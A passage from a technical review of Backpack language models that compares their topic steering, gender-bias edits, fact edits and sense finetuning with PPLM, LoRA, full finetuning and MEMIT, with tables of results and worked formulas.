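| Model and setting | On topic | Topic words in the text | MAUVE |
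|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step 0.01 | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| PPLM, step 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
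| PPLM, step 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |

At about 24% accuracy, the Backpack's MAUVE score is 0.90 and PPLM's is 0.81. The gap is much wider at higher accuracy, with the Backpack scoring 0.83 at 35.3% and PPLM scoring 0.41 at 37.7%. At 37.7%, about one in eight tokens in PPLM's output is a topic word, so PPLM seems to get much of its accuracy by repeating topic words. PPLM is also much slower. In *backpacks-flash-attn*, the repository for the original code, Hewitt advises splitting the PPLM runs across several jobs.

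The Backpack clearly does better in this comparison, but nearly two thirds of its texts still miss the topic at the highest strength. Some of the successes are also doubtful. For each topic, Hewitt and colleagues print the first text at strength 2 that satisfied the classifier. The fashion text starts like an article about a fashion label and then repeats "fashion" over and over, with an occasional "style" or "week". The food text mentions food trucks and food processors in its first sentence and soon turns into a report about a shooting. MAUVE doesn't reliably detect such failures, because it pools the texts from all 17 topics and a few bad ones barely affect the score.

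Chen and Kim found a flaw in the method that may explain the repetition. Multiplying every contribution by 3.3 would also multiply all differences between logits by 3.3, which would turn odds of 2 to 1 between two words into almost 10 to 1. As the factors grow, the model therefore assigns more and more probability to a single word, regardless of the topic. The decay should counteract this, but evidently didn't in the fashion text.

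Chen and Kim corrected for the effect by dividing the whole sum by the root mean square of the factors. If a text's senses fell into the four groups in the same proportions as the whole vocabulary, strength 3's factors of 3.3, 3 and 1 would become about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.5. The correction turns unrelated senses down as well as turning related ones up. Accuracy rose to 30.8% at strength 2 and 42.8% at strength 3, and the share of topic words rose to 2.4% and 4.8%. Chen and Kim report 21 topics instead of 17, so the comparison with the earlier figures may not be exact. They ran out of time to compute MAUVE, so it is unclear whether the texts got better or just more repetitive.

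### Sense 10 and the gender of professions

The gender edit is much narrower, since it changes one sense of one word at a time. While inspecting sense vectors, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns encodes the stereotype about who does the job. These are some of its most extreme scores for two nouns:

| Sense 10 of "nurse" | Score | Sense 10 of "developer" | Score |
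|---|---|---|---|
| professional | +12.21 | HR | −12.13 |
| She | +11.62 | she | −12.15 |
| he | −11.39 | corruption | −12.34 |
| his | −12.63 | her | −13.02 |
| himself | −13.38 | herself | −15.14 |

For "developer", the stereotype appears mostly as low scores for female pronouns rather than high scores for male ones. The lists also contain words unrelated to pronouns, such as "professional" and "corruption", and a deletion affects those words too.

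Multiplying sense 10 of the noun by a number below 1 reduces the bias, and multiplying by 0 deletes that sense. This doesn't change sense 10 of other words, so sense 10 of "science" can still make "settled" more likely.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this on 40 nouns from WinoBias, a dataset of stereotypically gendered occupations. They put each noun into 13 sentence openings that a pronoun could continue, such as "My nurse said that", which makes 520 prompts. Their measure is the bias ratio:

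bias ratio = average over prompts of the larger of p(he)/p(she) and p(she)/p(he)

A model that always gave the two pronouns equal probability would score 1. Besides deleting the sense completely, the paper fitted the best fraction of it to remove for each noun, using five separate prompts such as "The nurse came into the room. When".

| Model | Edit | Bias ratio | Reported reduction | Fall in the ratio itself |
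|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | none | 4.34 | | |
| Backpack | sense 10 deleted | 2.88 | 44% | 34% |
| Backpack | fitted fraction of sense 10 removed | 2.16 | 65% | 50% |
| Transformer | none | 7.02 | | |
| Transformer | gender direction removed from the embedding | 6.72 | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer | fitted fraction of that direction removed | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |

The reported percentages are reductions of the excess over 1:

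(4.34 − 2.88) / (4.34 − 1) = 0.44

(4.34 − 2.16) / (4.34 − 1) = 0.65

Measuring the reduction relative to 1 is sensible because 1 is the lowest possible ratio, but a reader who sees "65%" might expect the ratio to have dropped to about 1.5. In a single sentence, a ratio of 4.34 gives one pronoun 81% of the two pronouns' combined probability. The best edit lowers the ratio to 2.16, which still clearly favors that pronoun, at 68%.

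A few extreme prompts can also dominate the average. If nine prompts were perfectly balanced and a tenth favoured one pronoun by 30 to 1, the bias ratio would be 3.9. The published figures don't show whether the edit helped most of the nouns or mainly fixed a few extreme ones.

Unless some of the fitted multipliers were negative, the only way to do better than deleting the sense is to keep part of it. So for some nouns, deletion probably produced a gender bias in the opposite direction, as in the invented example with two sentences about a nurse.

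### How far the gender result goes

The test is very limited, and Hewitt and colleagues themselves describe it as a limited setting. Six of the 13 openings are variations on "My nurse said" and "My nurse believes that", and two more differ only in their last word, "When" or "Then". Some are garbled, such as "A nurse went to chat over to chat before". One of the 40 nouns is "construction", presumably left over from "construction worker", so the test includes the prompt "My construction said that".

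Each opening mentions only one person and gives no hint of their gender. The test therefore doesn't cover sentences like "The nurse took off her coat and said that", in which "she" is the right continuation. Deleting a sense that favours "she" also makes "she" less likely relative to "he" in these sentences. The word "her" would probably keep "she" well ahead, but this needs checking.

The measure also ignores "they", which fits most of the prompts. Hewitt and colleagues mention that the edit made "they" slightly more likely relative to "he" and "she". That seems harmless or even welcome here, but the bias ratio doesn't measure the combined probability of "he" and "she", so an edit that nearly eliminated both could still get a perfect score of 1.

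The transformer's poor result is partly due to a weak method. Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "she" from that of "he" to get a gender direction, then removed the part of each profession's embedding that lay along that direction. The method comes from a 2016 study of word2vec-style vectors, which don't have to pass through a transformer's blocks before they affect a prediction. The forum post *Bias Mitigation in Language Models by Steering Features* argues that even for plain word vectors, the method mostly hides gender bias instead of removing it.

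Activation steering would be a stronger baseline. It adds a vector to a transformer's internal states while the model processes a text. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to gender bias, but nobody seems to have compared it with the sense 10 edit on the same prompts. The 2023 result shows only that the Backpack is easier to correct than a transformer when the edit changes one fixed vector per word.

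The Backpack was also less biased to begin with. Its bias ratio before any edit was 4.34, well below the transformer's 6.72 after editing. Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis about why. The architecture may not have much to do with it, since they had only one trained model of each kind, and starting bias varies a good deal between Backpacks. Skianis and colleagues trained two Backpacks, with 170 million and 350 million parameters, on the same amount of the same web text. On a logarithmic scale, their starting biases differ by 0.45, nearly as much as the 0.48 between the 2023 Backpack and transformer. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and averaged differently.

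### Later tests of the gender edit

Skianis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with their own models, 20 profession nouns and six sentence templates. For each noun, they calculated how differently each sense scores "he" and "she" and picked the sense with the largest difference, rather than assuming that the stereotype was in sense 10. They then halved that sense's weight, set it to zero, or reversed its sign so that the sense had the opposite effect.

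Their bias measure is the average size of the log-odds between "he" and "she". It is 0 for a balanced model and less sensitive to extreme prompts than the bias ratio. They also measured side effects, which the 2023 experiment had not done, by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the probabilities of all non-gendered tokens before and after the edit. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. The table omits the halved weights, which had smaller effects throughout. In the "signed" models, weights can be negative.

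| Model | Bias before | Sense removed | Sense reversed | KL, removed | KL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 70M | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary, 170M | 1.74 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.052 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary, 350M | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.037 | 0.233 |
| Signed, 70M | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| Signed, 170M | 1.92 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Signed, 350M | 1.49 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.011 | 0.042 |

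Removing one sense reduced the bias in every model, which is good evidence that the 2023 result wasn't a quirk of one training run or of sense 10. The effect was also similar in size. Removal cut the bias by 31% in the ordinary 170-million-parameter Backpack, while the 2023 fall from 4.34 to 2.88 is a reduction of about 28% on a log scale. This comparison is approximate, because the logarithm of an average isn't quite the average of the logarithms. The reductions at the other two sizes were smaller, at 14% and 25%.

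In the two larger ordinary Backpacks, reversing the sense was barely more effective than removing it and had three to six times the side effects, probably because reversal overshoots for many nouns.

Reversal cuts bias by a larger percentage in the signed models (39.7% at 170 million parameters), as Skianis and colleagues emphasise, but these models also start out more biased. After reversal, the signed 170-million model has a bias of 1.16 and a KL divergence of 0.056, practically the same as the 1.20 and 0.052 obtained by removing the sense from the ordinary model. At 350 million parameters, removal in the ordinary model gives slightly lower values on both measures. These figures therefore offer no clear reason to give up the constant direction of the senses in order to get a model with little gender bias.

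None of the edits changed perplexity on ordinary text by more than 0.004. This is reassuring but not surprising, since an edit to 20 nouns has no effect on passages that don't contain them. The KL divergence is more informative because it measures how much the model's predictions change right after the edited words. But it doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed, so the effect on words like "professional" is unknown.

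Sun and Hewitt also tried a gender edit on Chinese Backpacks. Afzali and colleagues applied the idea to their search ranker. Their edit is broader than the original because it covers every word in the vocabulary. They ranked the sense indices by gender sensitivity and multiplied all senses at the top two indices by 0.7 or 0.5.

To measure bias, they took 1,765 search queries that don't mention gender and compared how much female and male vocabulary appeared in the top-ranked passages. Halving the two indices lowered the difference by 10% to 17%, depending on how many passages they counted. In the top ten, it fell from 0.064 to 0.053. The ranking quality score fell slightly, from 0.334 to 0.325, but was still higher than that of the comparable GPT-2 model.

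This suggests that the senses are useful for more than choosing pronouns, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The bias score averages signed differences, so queries that lean towards women cancel out queries that lean towards men. Halving two indices also weakens everything else they encode, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. And because the ranker runs the sum of senses through a non-linear network, weakening a gender sense may not always move a passage's score in the same direction.

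### Making the MacBook an HP product

The fact edit replaces one association of a word with another. In the main example, Hewitt and colleagues wanted "MacBook" to evoke HP instead of Apple. They changed all 16 senses of "MacBook", each in proportion to how strongly it favoured "Apple".

The edit is a projection followed by an addition. Let c be one sense vector of "MacBook", r the embedding of "Apple" (the association to remove) and a the embedding of "HP" (the one to add). The sense's score for "Apple" is c·r. To bring it to zero, one subtracts the part of c that points along r:

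c′ = c − (c·r / ‖r‖²) r

Here ‖r‖² is r·r, the squared length of r. The new score for "Apple" is c·r − (c·r / ‖r‖²)(r·r), which is 0. One then adds enough of a to give "HP" the score that "Apple" has lost:

c″ = c′ + (c·r / ‖a‖²) a

The added part gives "HP" a score of exactly c·r. A sense that strongly raised the score of "Apple" now raises the score of "HP", one that lowered "Apple" now lowers "HP", and one that didn't affect "Apple" stays the same.

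The formula in the 2023 paper combines both steps:

c″ = c + (c·r / D)(a/φ − r), with φ = ‖a‖² / ‖r‖²

This agrees with the derivation if D is ‖r‖², the squared length of the embedding of "Apple". The paper instead has the squared length of the sense vector of "Apple" at the same index. With that denominator, the formula isn't a projection, because the score for "Apple" becomes

c·r × (1 − ‖r‖² / D)

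and this is zero only if the sense vector happens to be as long as the embedding. The table shows how much the denominator can matter. It uses invented scores and assumes that both embeddings have length 1. They are perpendicular except in the third row.

| Edit | Score for "Apple" | Score for "HP" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| True projection | 0 | 6 |
| True projection, embeddings with a cosine of 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
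| Published formula, sense vector of "Apple" twice as long as its embedding | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Published formula, sense vector half as long as the embedding | −15 | 21 |

In the fourth row, the sense still scores "Apple" above "HP". In the last, it would push "HP" into almost any sentence about a MacBook. The denominator is most likely a misprint, since Hewitt and colleagues describe the step as a projection and their explanation of φ fits the correct version. Anyone reimplementing the edit should use ‖r‖².

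The third row shows a limitation of the correct version. Apple and HP both make computers, so their embeddings probably overlap, and adding "HP" puts back a little of "Apple". To avoid this, one could add only the part of the "HP" embedding perpendicular to the "Apple" embedding.

The edit also changes the scores of words the editor didn't choose. When a sense favours "Apple", the edit lowers that sense's score for any token whose embedding is more like that of "Apple" than that of "HP", and raises it for tokens more like "HP". This is partly intended, since a MacBook made by HP shouldn't run Apple's software. Chen and Kim suggest using their groups of similarly treated words to predict which other tokens an edit will affect, but they didn't try it on this example.

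The evidence that the edit works consists of three samples of generated text. One describes the MacBook as known for its form factor, then discusses HP's Linux-based strategy. In another, HP follows up the MacBook with a 15-year flood of laptops. The third comes from a separate edit that changed the American football player Tom Brady's team from the Patriots to the Colts, and it mentions his role on the Colts. The samples read about as well as other text from a model this small, and the new association carries over into new sentences.

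Hewitt and colleagues call this a qualitative proof of concept, and the script in Hewitt's repository is for trying out prompts interactively. They report no success rate, no comparison with other ways of editing facts and no check on what else changed. Nobody seems to have tested this projection more thoroughly since.

Some of the method's limits follow from the architecture. The edit changes only the sense vectors of "MacBook", so it does not affect the prompt "Apple's best-known laptop is the", which the model can still complete with "MacBook". Similarly, in an article that mentions the iPhone, the senses of "iPhone" will still raise the score of "Apple". The method is therefore better described as changing a word's associations than as changing a fact.

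### What the guarantee is worth in practice

The direction of a hand edit's effect is guaranteed, whatever the text. For example, deleting a sense vector that favours "she" over "he" can only move the odds towards "he".

The upper limit on how far an edit can move the odds is too loose to be of much help. Sense 10 of "nurse" gives "he" a score of −11.39. If the sense had its maximum weight of 1, deleting it would multiply the odds of "he" against a word with a score of zero by about 88,000. But in the 170-million-parameter Backpack of Skianis and colleagues, removing the most gendered sense only reduced the typical odds between the pronouns from about 5.7:1 to about 3.3:1. The weights on such senses must usually be far below 1, and they differ from sentence to sentence. Researchers therefore have to measure how much bias an edit removes, how much remains in other senses or in the weight network,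 and how often the edit overshoots.

The guarantee also covers only single predictions, while people mostly use language models to write whole texts. Each word the model writes adds 16 more senses, which can amplify a small change. In the topic experiment, every factor was positive, so every sense kept its direction, but one text still degenerated into a string of "fashion". One has to generate text and read some of it to find such problems, because the classifier and MAUVE can both miss them.

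Finally, the guarantee doesn't help anyone choose the right sense. Cruz and Aji added sense vectors to a transformer and, in 5,161 cases, boosted a single sense to see whether suitable substitutes for a word became more likely. This worked about half the time with randomly chosen senses and 90% of the time with senses chosen using the model's top predictions. Hewitt and colleagues found sense 10 by looking through word lists, which would be slow to repeat for every association to be changed. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues automated this step with a method that uses an example to select the senses and learns how to change them.

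## Sense finetuning: learning edits from single examples

With sense finetuning, a person writes an example sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", instead of searching through word lists. The method then selects which of the 804,112 sense vectors to change and calculates how to change them. Hewitt and colleagues introduced it in 2024, along with a test for comparing it with other model-editing methods.

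### One plain example per behaviour

Hewitt and colleagues train the model on one plain statement of each thing it should learn, which they call a canonical example, and then test it on other text about the same thing. After learning "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti", for example, the model has to produce "Bucuresti" at the end of a flowery paragraph about Romania.

The edit also has to leave the rest of the model intact. In his thesis, Hewitt compares a good edit to a good medicine, which fixes one problem without causing others. The test enforces this through the model's average loss on ordinary web text:

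loss after editing / loss before editing ≤ 1 + ε

Hewitt and colleagues set ε to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, so the loss may rise by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The main English Backpack has a perplexity of 20.1, which could rise only to about 20.16 under the loosest limit and 20.1006 under the strictest.

There are six datasets:

| Dataset | Canonical example | Success on a test text | Examples | Test texts |
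|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | The capital of Romania is Bucuresti | capital gets at least 20% probability | 119 | 583 |
| Companies | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | name gets at least 5% | 86 | 403 |
| Stereotypes | An aspect of researchers is coldhearted (to unlearn) | stereotype gets less than 0.1% | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| Gender | The nurse said she / he | pronouns within a factor of 1.5 of each other | 20 | 360 |
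| Hard syntax | The pilots screen (not "screens") incoming flight data | right verb form at least 16 times as likely as the wrong one | 240 | 360 |
| Temporal | a paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | a name from her Wikipedia entry gets at least 5% | 76 | 486 |

The thresholds for facts are low because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. For instance, "the" and "near" are reasonable continuations of "The capital of Mauritius is", as is the city's name.

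The test texts are harder than the training examples, but how much harder varies widely by dataset. The country test paragraphs, written by GPT-4, average 110 tokens, against 10 for the canonical examples. The stereotype test sentences are no longer than the examples, though they come from a different source. The temporal dataset, which covers people and things that became newsworthy after 2019, differs from the others because its training texts are paragraphs by GPT-4, and the test can require a fact that the paragraph never mentions, such as a singer's birthplace.

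### Choosing which senses to change

The method gives every sense vector c an importance score for each example:

importance(c) = (weight of c, summed over the answer's tokens) − λ × (average total weight of c in an ordinary text)

The weights are the sense weights from the weight network. Hewitt and colleagues set λ to 1,000 in nearly all their experiments, which heavily penalises any sense that ordinary text uses often. One of their examples is "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The tokenizer splits "Nauru" into pieces, including "aur", and "Yaren" into "Y" and "aren". The numbers in this table are invented:

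| Sense of | Weight for "Y" | Weight for "aren" | Average total in an ordinary text | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aur" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.7 |
| "capital" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −98.9 |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | −4,999.5 |

The sense of "capital" contributes most to the answer here, but changing it would push every country's capital towards "Yaren". The penalty rules out that sense, so the method selects senses of "aur", as it did in the real experiment. In effect, the formula selects senses of the rare token in the sentence, which is usually what the sentence is about.

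For each example, the method selects the 5 to 12 highest-scoring senses, a number that is tuned. It then trains the selected senses from all the examples together. With eight senses per country, 119 countries need at most 952 sense vectors, or about 0.1% of the total. The method stores its changes outside the shared sense network and freezes everything else, including the weight network.

Training minimises the loss on the examples plus a penalty:

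total = (loss on the examples) + μ × (KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text)

The penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions elsewhere, and μ sets its strength. Hewitt and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for the finetuning methods they compared with theirs.

### What one training step does

The Backpack's linear final step makes it possible to write down exactly how an example changes a sense. Suppose the right answer is a single token y. With o as the final state and E_w as the embedding of token w, the loss is

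L = −log p(y) = −E_y·o + log Σ_w exp(E_w·o)

Its derivative with respect to the final state is

∂L/∂o = −E_y + Σ_w p(w)E_w = −(E_y − Ē)

Here Ē is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The sense c enters the final state only as α times c, and its weight α doesn't depend on c. The derivative with respect to c is therefore −α(E_y − Ē), and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces c with

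c + ηα(E_y − Ē)

The update moves the sense vector towards E_y, the embedding of the correct word, and away from Ē, the average of all the word embeddings weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The steps shrink as the model learns, because Ē approaches E_y as p(y) approaches 1. Word2vec's CBOW model updates its word vectors by the same formula, with 1/8 in place of α when the window has eight words.

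In the four-word example from the first section, "that" had a probability of 0.08. Suppose "that" is the right answer, the chosen sense has a weight of 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. Ē is then (0.68, 0.25) and E_y − Ē is (−0.98, −0.65). The sense moves by half of this difference because its update is scaled by its weight. The final state moves by a quarter because the sense is multiplied by the same weight again in the sum. The probability of "that" rises to 0.11. Finetuning on one word can also make similar words more likely. Here the probability of "your" rises from 0.15 to 0.18, because its embedding lies on the same side of the average.

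In a different text, the same sense may have another weight, α′. The training step changes the logit of each token w in that text by

ηαα′ × E_w·(E_y − Ē)

Only the weight α′ depends on the new text, and it is never negative. If a step raises "Y" relative to some other token in the example, it can't lower "Y" relative to that token anywhere else. In the variant by Skianis and colleagues, which allows negative weights, the same step could lower "Y" relative to that token in a new text. Even in an ordinary Backpack, the edit has little effect on the new text if α′ is small, and sense finetuning does not increase α′.

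The other datasets use different losses, so the senses move differently. For a stereotype, the sign of the update flips and the sense moves away from the unwanted word. For gender, the loss is the absolute log-odds between the two pronouns, and Ē cancels out. If the model prefers "she" after "The nurse said", a step adds ηα(E_he − E_she) to each chosen sense. This edit is more precise than deleting sense 10, which removes everything the sense encodes.

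These formulas leave out the penalty and assume plain gradient descent. Hewitt and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each of a vector's 768 numbers separately, so the actual steps only roughly follow these directions.

In the Nauru example, training raised the scores of "Y" and "aren" in the chosen senses of "aur". Because "aur" is a word piece, the edit also affects any other word whose tokens include it. The edit works in only one direction. It has no effect on the next token after "Yaren is the capital of", because that prompt doesn't contain "aur".

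### Results on the 170-million-parameter Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two common methods, full finetuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full finetuning adjusts all the model's parameters. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding each pair's product to one of the model's matrices. It does this for some of the matrices. For a 768 by 3,072 feed-forward matrix, thin matrices of rank 8 have 30,720 numbers in total instead of about 2.4 million. LoRA saves memory and may also reduce overfitting.

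For each method and dataset, 25 random combinations of settings were tried on one set of examples and test texts, and the best combination was then used on a separate set. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, in the order sense finetuning / full finetuning / LoRA.

| Dataset | Success before | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% | Limit 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
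| Countries | 9.9% | 8.2 / 4.9 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 2.3 / 1.5 | 2.6 / 2.0 / 1.7 |
| Companies | 3.1% | 4.9 / 5.3 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 0.2 / −0.2 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 7.8 / 1.1 / 0.9 | 3.8 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gender | 9.2% | 13.9 / 5.2 / −0.9 | 11.7 / −0.6 / −0.1 | 12.0 / −0.5 / −0.8 |
| Hard syntax | 56.4% | 16.4 / 16.7 / 15.7 | 15.1 / 2.4 / 1.1 | 10.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Temporal | 23.0% | 0.5 / 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
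| Average | 29.6% | 8.6 / 5.7 / 3.4 | 6.0 / 0.8 / 0.6 | 4.8 / 0.3 / 0.1 |

Sense finetuning has the best average under every limit, and its lead is clearest under the two stricter ones. Full finetuning and LoRA change parameters that the model uses for every word, so they soon reach the loss limit. Sense finetuning changes only the vectors of a few mostly rare tokens, so predictions don't change in text without those tokens.

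The gains vary widely across datasets. Under the strictest limit, gender and hard syntax account for almost four fifths of the total gain. Both datasets measure a preference between two given words, which a small change to a sense vector can shift. The gains on facts are much smaller, and there is almost no gain on the temporal dataset. No method did well there, probably in part because the training paragraph often lacks the answer.

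Success rates after editing are still low for some datasets. Under the loosest limit, the Backpack gets 18% of the capitals right, and it gives the pronouns probabilities within a factor of 1.5 of each other in 23% of the gender texts.

Differences of about a point mean little, because the results depend partly on luck in the search for settings. The company gain is 0.6 under the 0.01% limit and 1.6 under the stricter 0.001% limit. Any model that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the search under the looser limit missed better settings that were available. The standard errors for both gains are only 0.2, so they don't capture this luck.

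### Where the edits go too far

A limit on average loss does little to protect rare words. "Nauru" is so rare in web text that even a very bad change to its senses would hardly affect the average. A method that picks rare tokens can therefore stay within the limit easily, and a separate test is needed to measure the effect on the edited words themselves.

Hewitt and colleagues tested edits on what they call hard negatives, texts in which an edit could easily do harm. For instance, after teaching the model a country's capital, they checked whether it could still name another city in that country, such as Kyoto in a sentence about Japan's temples. They measured the loss on the correct answer, which in some datasets is a whole phrase or sentence.

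Sense finetuning raised this loss, which started at 24.8, by an average of 2.2 under the loosest limit, 0.4 under the middle limit and 0.0 under the strictest. Full finetuning slightly lowered the loss under all three limits, and LoRA never raised it by more than 0.3.

Most of the damage was in two datasets. For stereotypes, the hard negatives are dictionary definitions of the stereotyped groups. Their loss rose by 7.2 under the loosest limit, which makes a typical definition about 1,300 times less likely as a whole. For hard syntax, the loss on ordinary sentences with the edited subjects and verbs rose by 5.4. The edits that gained 7.8 points on stereotypes therefore also removed some of the model's information about those groups. Under the strictest limit, the stereotype gain was only 1.9 points, but the model predicted the definitions as well as before.

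The gender edits did no measurable harm under any limit. Their hard negatives are texts that have already used a pronoun for the person, such as one about a nurse "with her steady hands", so the model has to continue with the same pronoun. The loss on that pronoun stayed at 1.7. This partly answers a worry about the hand edit of sense 10, which nobody had tested on such sentences. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the model can still copy the earlier pronoun. Full finetuning and LoRA both made ordinary transformers from the Pythia family noticeably worse at reusing the pronoun.

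### Adding the edits to a larger model

Few people would want to use a 170-million-parameter model just because it is easy to edit. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried to transfer the edits to GPT-J, an ordinary transformer with 6 billion parameters. They ran the original and the edited Backpack on the same text as GPT-J and added the difference between the two to GPT-J's prediction:

log p_new(w) = log p_GPT-J(w) + β × (log p_edited(w) − log p_original(w)) + constant

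The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor β is as close to 1 as the loss limit allows. GPT-J itself doesn't change, and the method needs only its output probabilities.

Running two Backpacks costs little more than running one. Sense finetuning doesn't alter the sense weights, so both models can share the output of the weight network, which does most of the work. It also follows that the difference in brackets has a simple form. Apart from a constant, it is

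Σ α(c) × (c_edited − c_original)·E_w

where the sum runs over the edited senses in the text. The correction to GPT-J is therefore a weighted sum of fixed lists of scores, just like a Backpack's own logits. It has the same guarantee of direction, and it is zero in texts without edited tokens.

In an invented example, GPT-J gives the right capital a probability of 10%, and the correction raises that capital's logit by 1.5 relative to all other tokens. The odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, from 0.11 to 0.50, and the probability becomes 33%, which passes the 20% threshold. A small correction can be enough because GPT-J's original predictions are far more accurate than the Backpack's.

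The next table compares the corrected GPT-J with GPT-J models that Hewitt and colleagues finetuned directly, in the order Backpack correction / full finetuning / LoRA.

| Dataset | Success before | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% | Limit 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42.8% | 11.2 / 9.2 / 10.9 | 6.4 / 3.2 / 11.1 | 4.2 / −0.1 / 3.5 |
| Companies | 13.6% | 5.1 / 11.6 / 16.0 | 1.0 / 1.9 / 16.6 | 2.0 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
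| Stereotypes | 68.9% | 9.1 / 2.2 / 0.5 | 4.0 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 1.9 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Gender | 13.6% | 6.1 / 22.1 / 5.6 | 5.0 / 2.4 / 2.3 | 4.7 / 0.2 / 0.3 |
| Hard syntax | 54.5% | 18.7 / 24.2 / 31.7 | 18.1 / 6.1 / 6.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 / 2.0 |
| Temporal | 47.8% | −0.7 / −0.3 / 0.0 | −0.6 / −0.4 / −0.3 | 0.0 / −0.4 / 0.4 |
| Average | 40.2% | 8.3 / 11.5 / 10.8 | 5.6 / 2.3 / 6.1 | 4.1 / 0.0 / 1.0 |

The correction does better on average than both finetuning methods only under the strictest limit, with 4.1 points versus 1.0. LoRA is slightly ahead under the middle limit, and both finetuning methods are ahead under the loosest. The abstract of an earlier version, *Teaching language models with canonical examples*, omits this restriction and says the combination outperforms a finetuned GPT-J.

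Some edits transfer from the Backpack to GPT-J better than others. Under the strictest limit, the syntax edit gains 11.9 points in GPT-J and 10.6 in the Backpack, but the gender edit gains only 4.7 in GPT-J, compared with 12.0 in the Backpack. This is probably because training stops changing a sense of "nurse" once the Backpack's own pronouns are balanced, and GPT-J may need a larger or smaller correction. For edits about company bosses under the middle limit, finetuning GPT-J directly with LoRA gains 16.6 points, while the correction gains 1.0.

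The Backpack's win under the strictest limit may also be partly due to the experimental setup. Hewitt and colleagues tried only 10 combinations of settings for finetuning GPT-J, compared with 25 for the Backpack, although they had found all methods very sensitive to the learning rate. They also ran GPT-J in a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. If the trained parameters were in that format too, rounding could have erased many of the tiny updates that the strictest limit allows.

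### A rival that knows the subject

MEMIT, an editing method for transformers from 2022, changes some of the feed-forward matrices so that a given subject leads to a new answer. It normally needs someone to mark the subject, such as "Renault" in "The CEO of Renault is". Hewitt and colleagues tested it with and without this help on the largest Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, under the 0.01% limit:

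| Dataset | Gain without the subject marked | Gain with the subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Companies | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Gender | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Hard syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 |

With the subject marked, MEMIT gains far more on the first three datasets than the Backpack correction does on GPT-J under the same limit. The base models differ, but they are similar in size and the gaps are large. Marking the subject of a fact also takes little work. Going by these figures, MEMIT is therefore probably the better choice for someone who mainly wants to correct facts or pronouns in a large transformer. Sense finetuning, however, finds the relevant token by itself and also works for verb forms and stereotypes. Hewitt and colleagues give no MEMIT results for the Backpack.

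### Work since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the sense finetuning experiments or extended the method. Skianis et al. and Cruz and Aji both cite the method, but they scale senses by fixed factors instead of learning the changes from examples.

The methods that sense finetuning competes with have since improved. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) argues that finetuning had a poor reputation as an editing method because of flawed implementations. Its version trains only selected parts of the model, and it handled 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Hewitt and colleagues had taken more care than most with their finetuning baselines, using the penalty and searching over settings. Still, finding out whether sense finetuning keeps its lead would require running the newer method under the same loss limits.

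It is still difficult to make an edit work in new kinds of text by locating and changing particular parameters. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), MEMIT, one such method, scored 58.7% on an unfamiliar type of task after 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 43.1% after 10,000. The paper's method, which has the model reason in words about the edit, still scored 85.2% after 10,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also recommends relying on a model's ability to combine pieces of knowledge, rather than expecting the edit to cover every case. A small Backpack has little of this ability.

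In his August 2024 thesis, Hewitt wrote that the fixes a Backpack allows were "too low-level" to interest enough other researchers, and that he thought the architecture was unlikely to become popular.

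## Chinese Backpacks: building word meaning from characters

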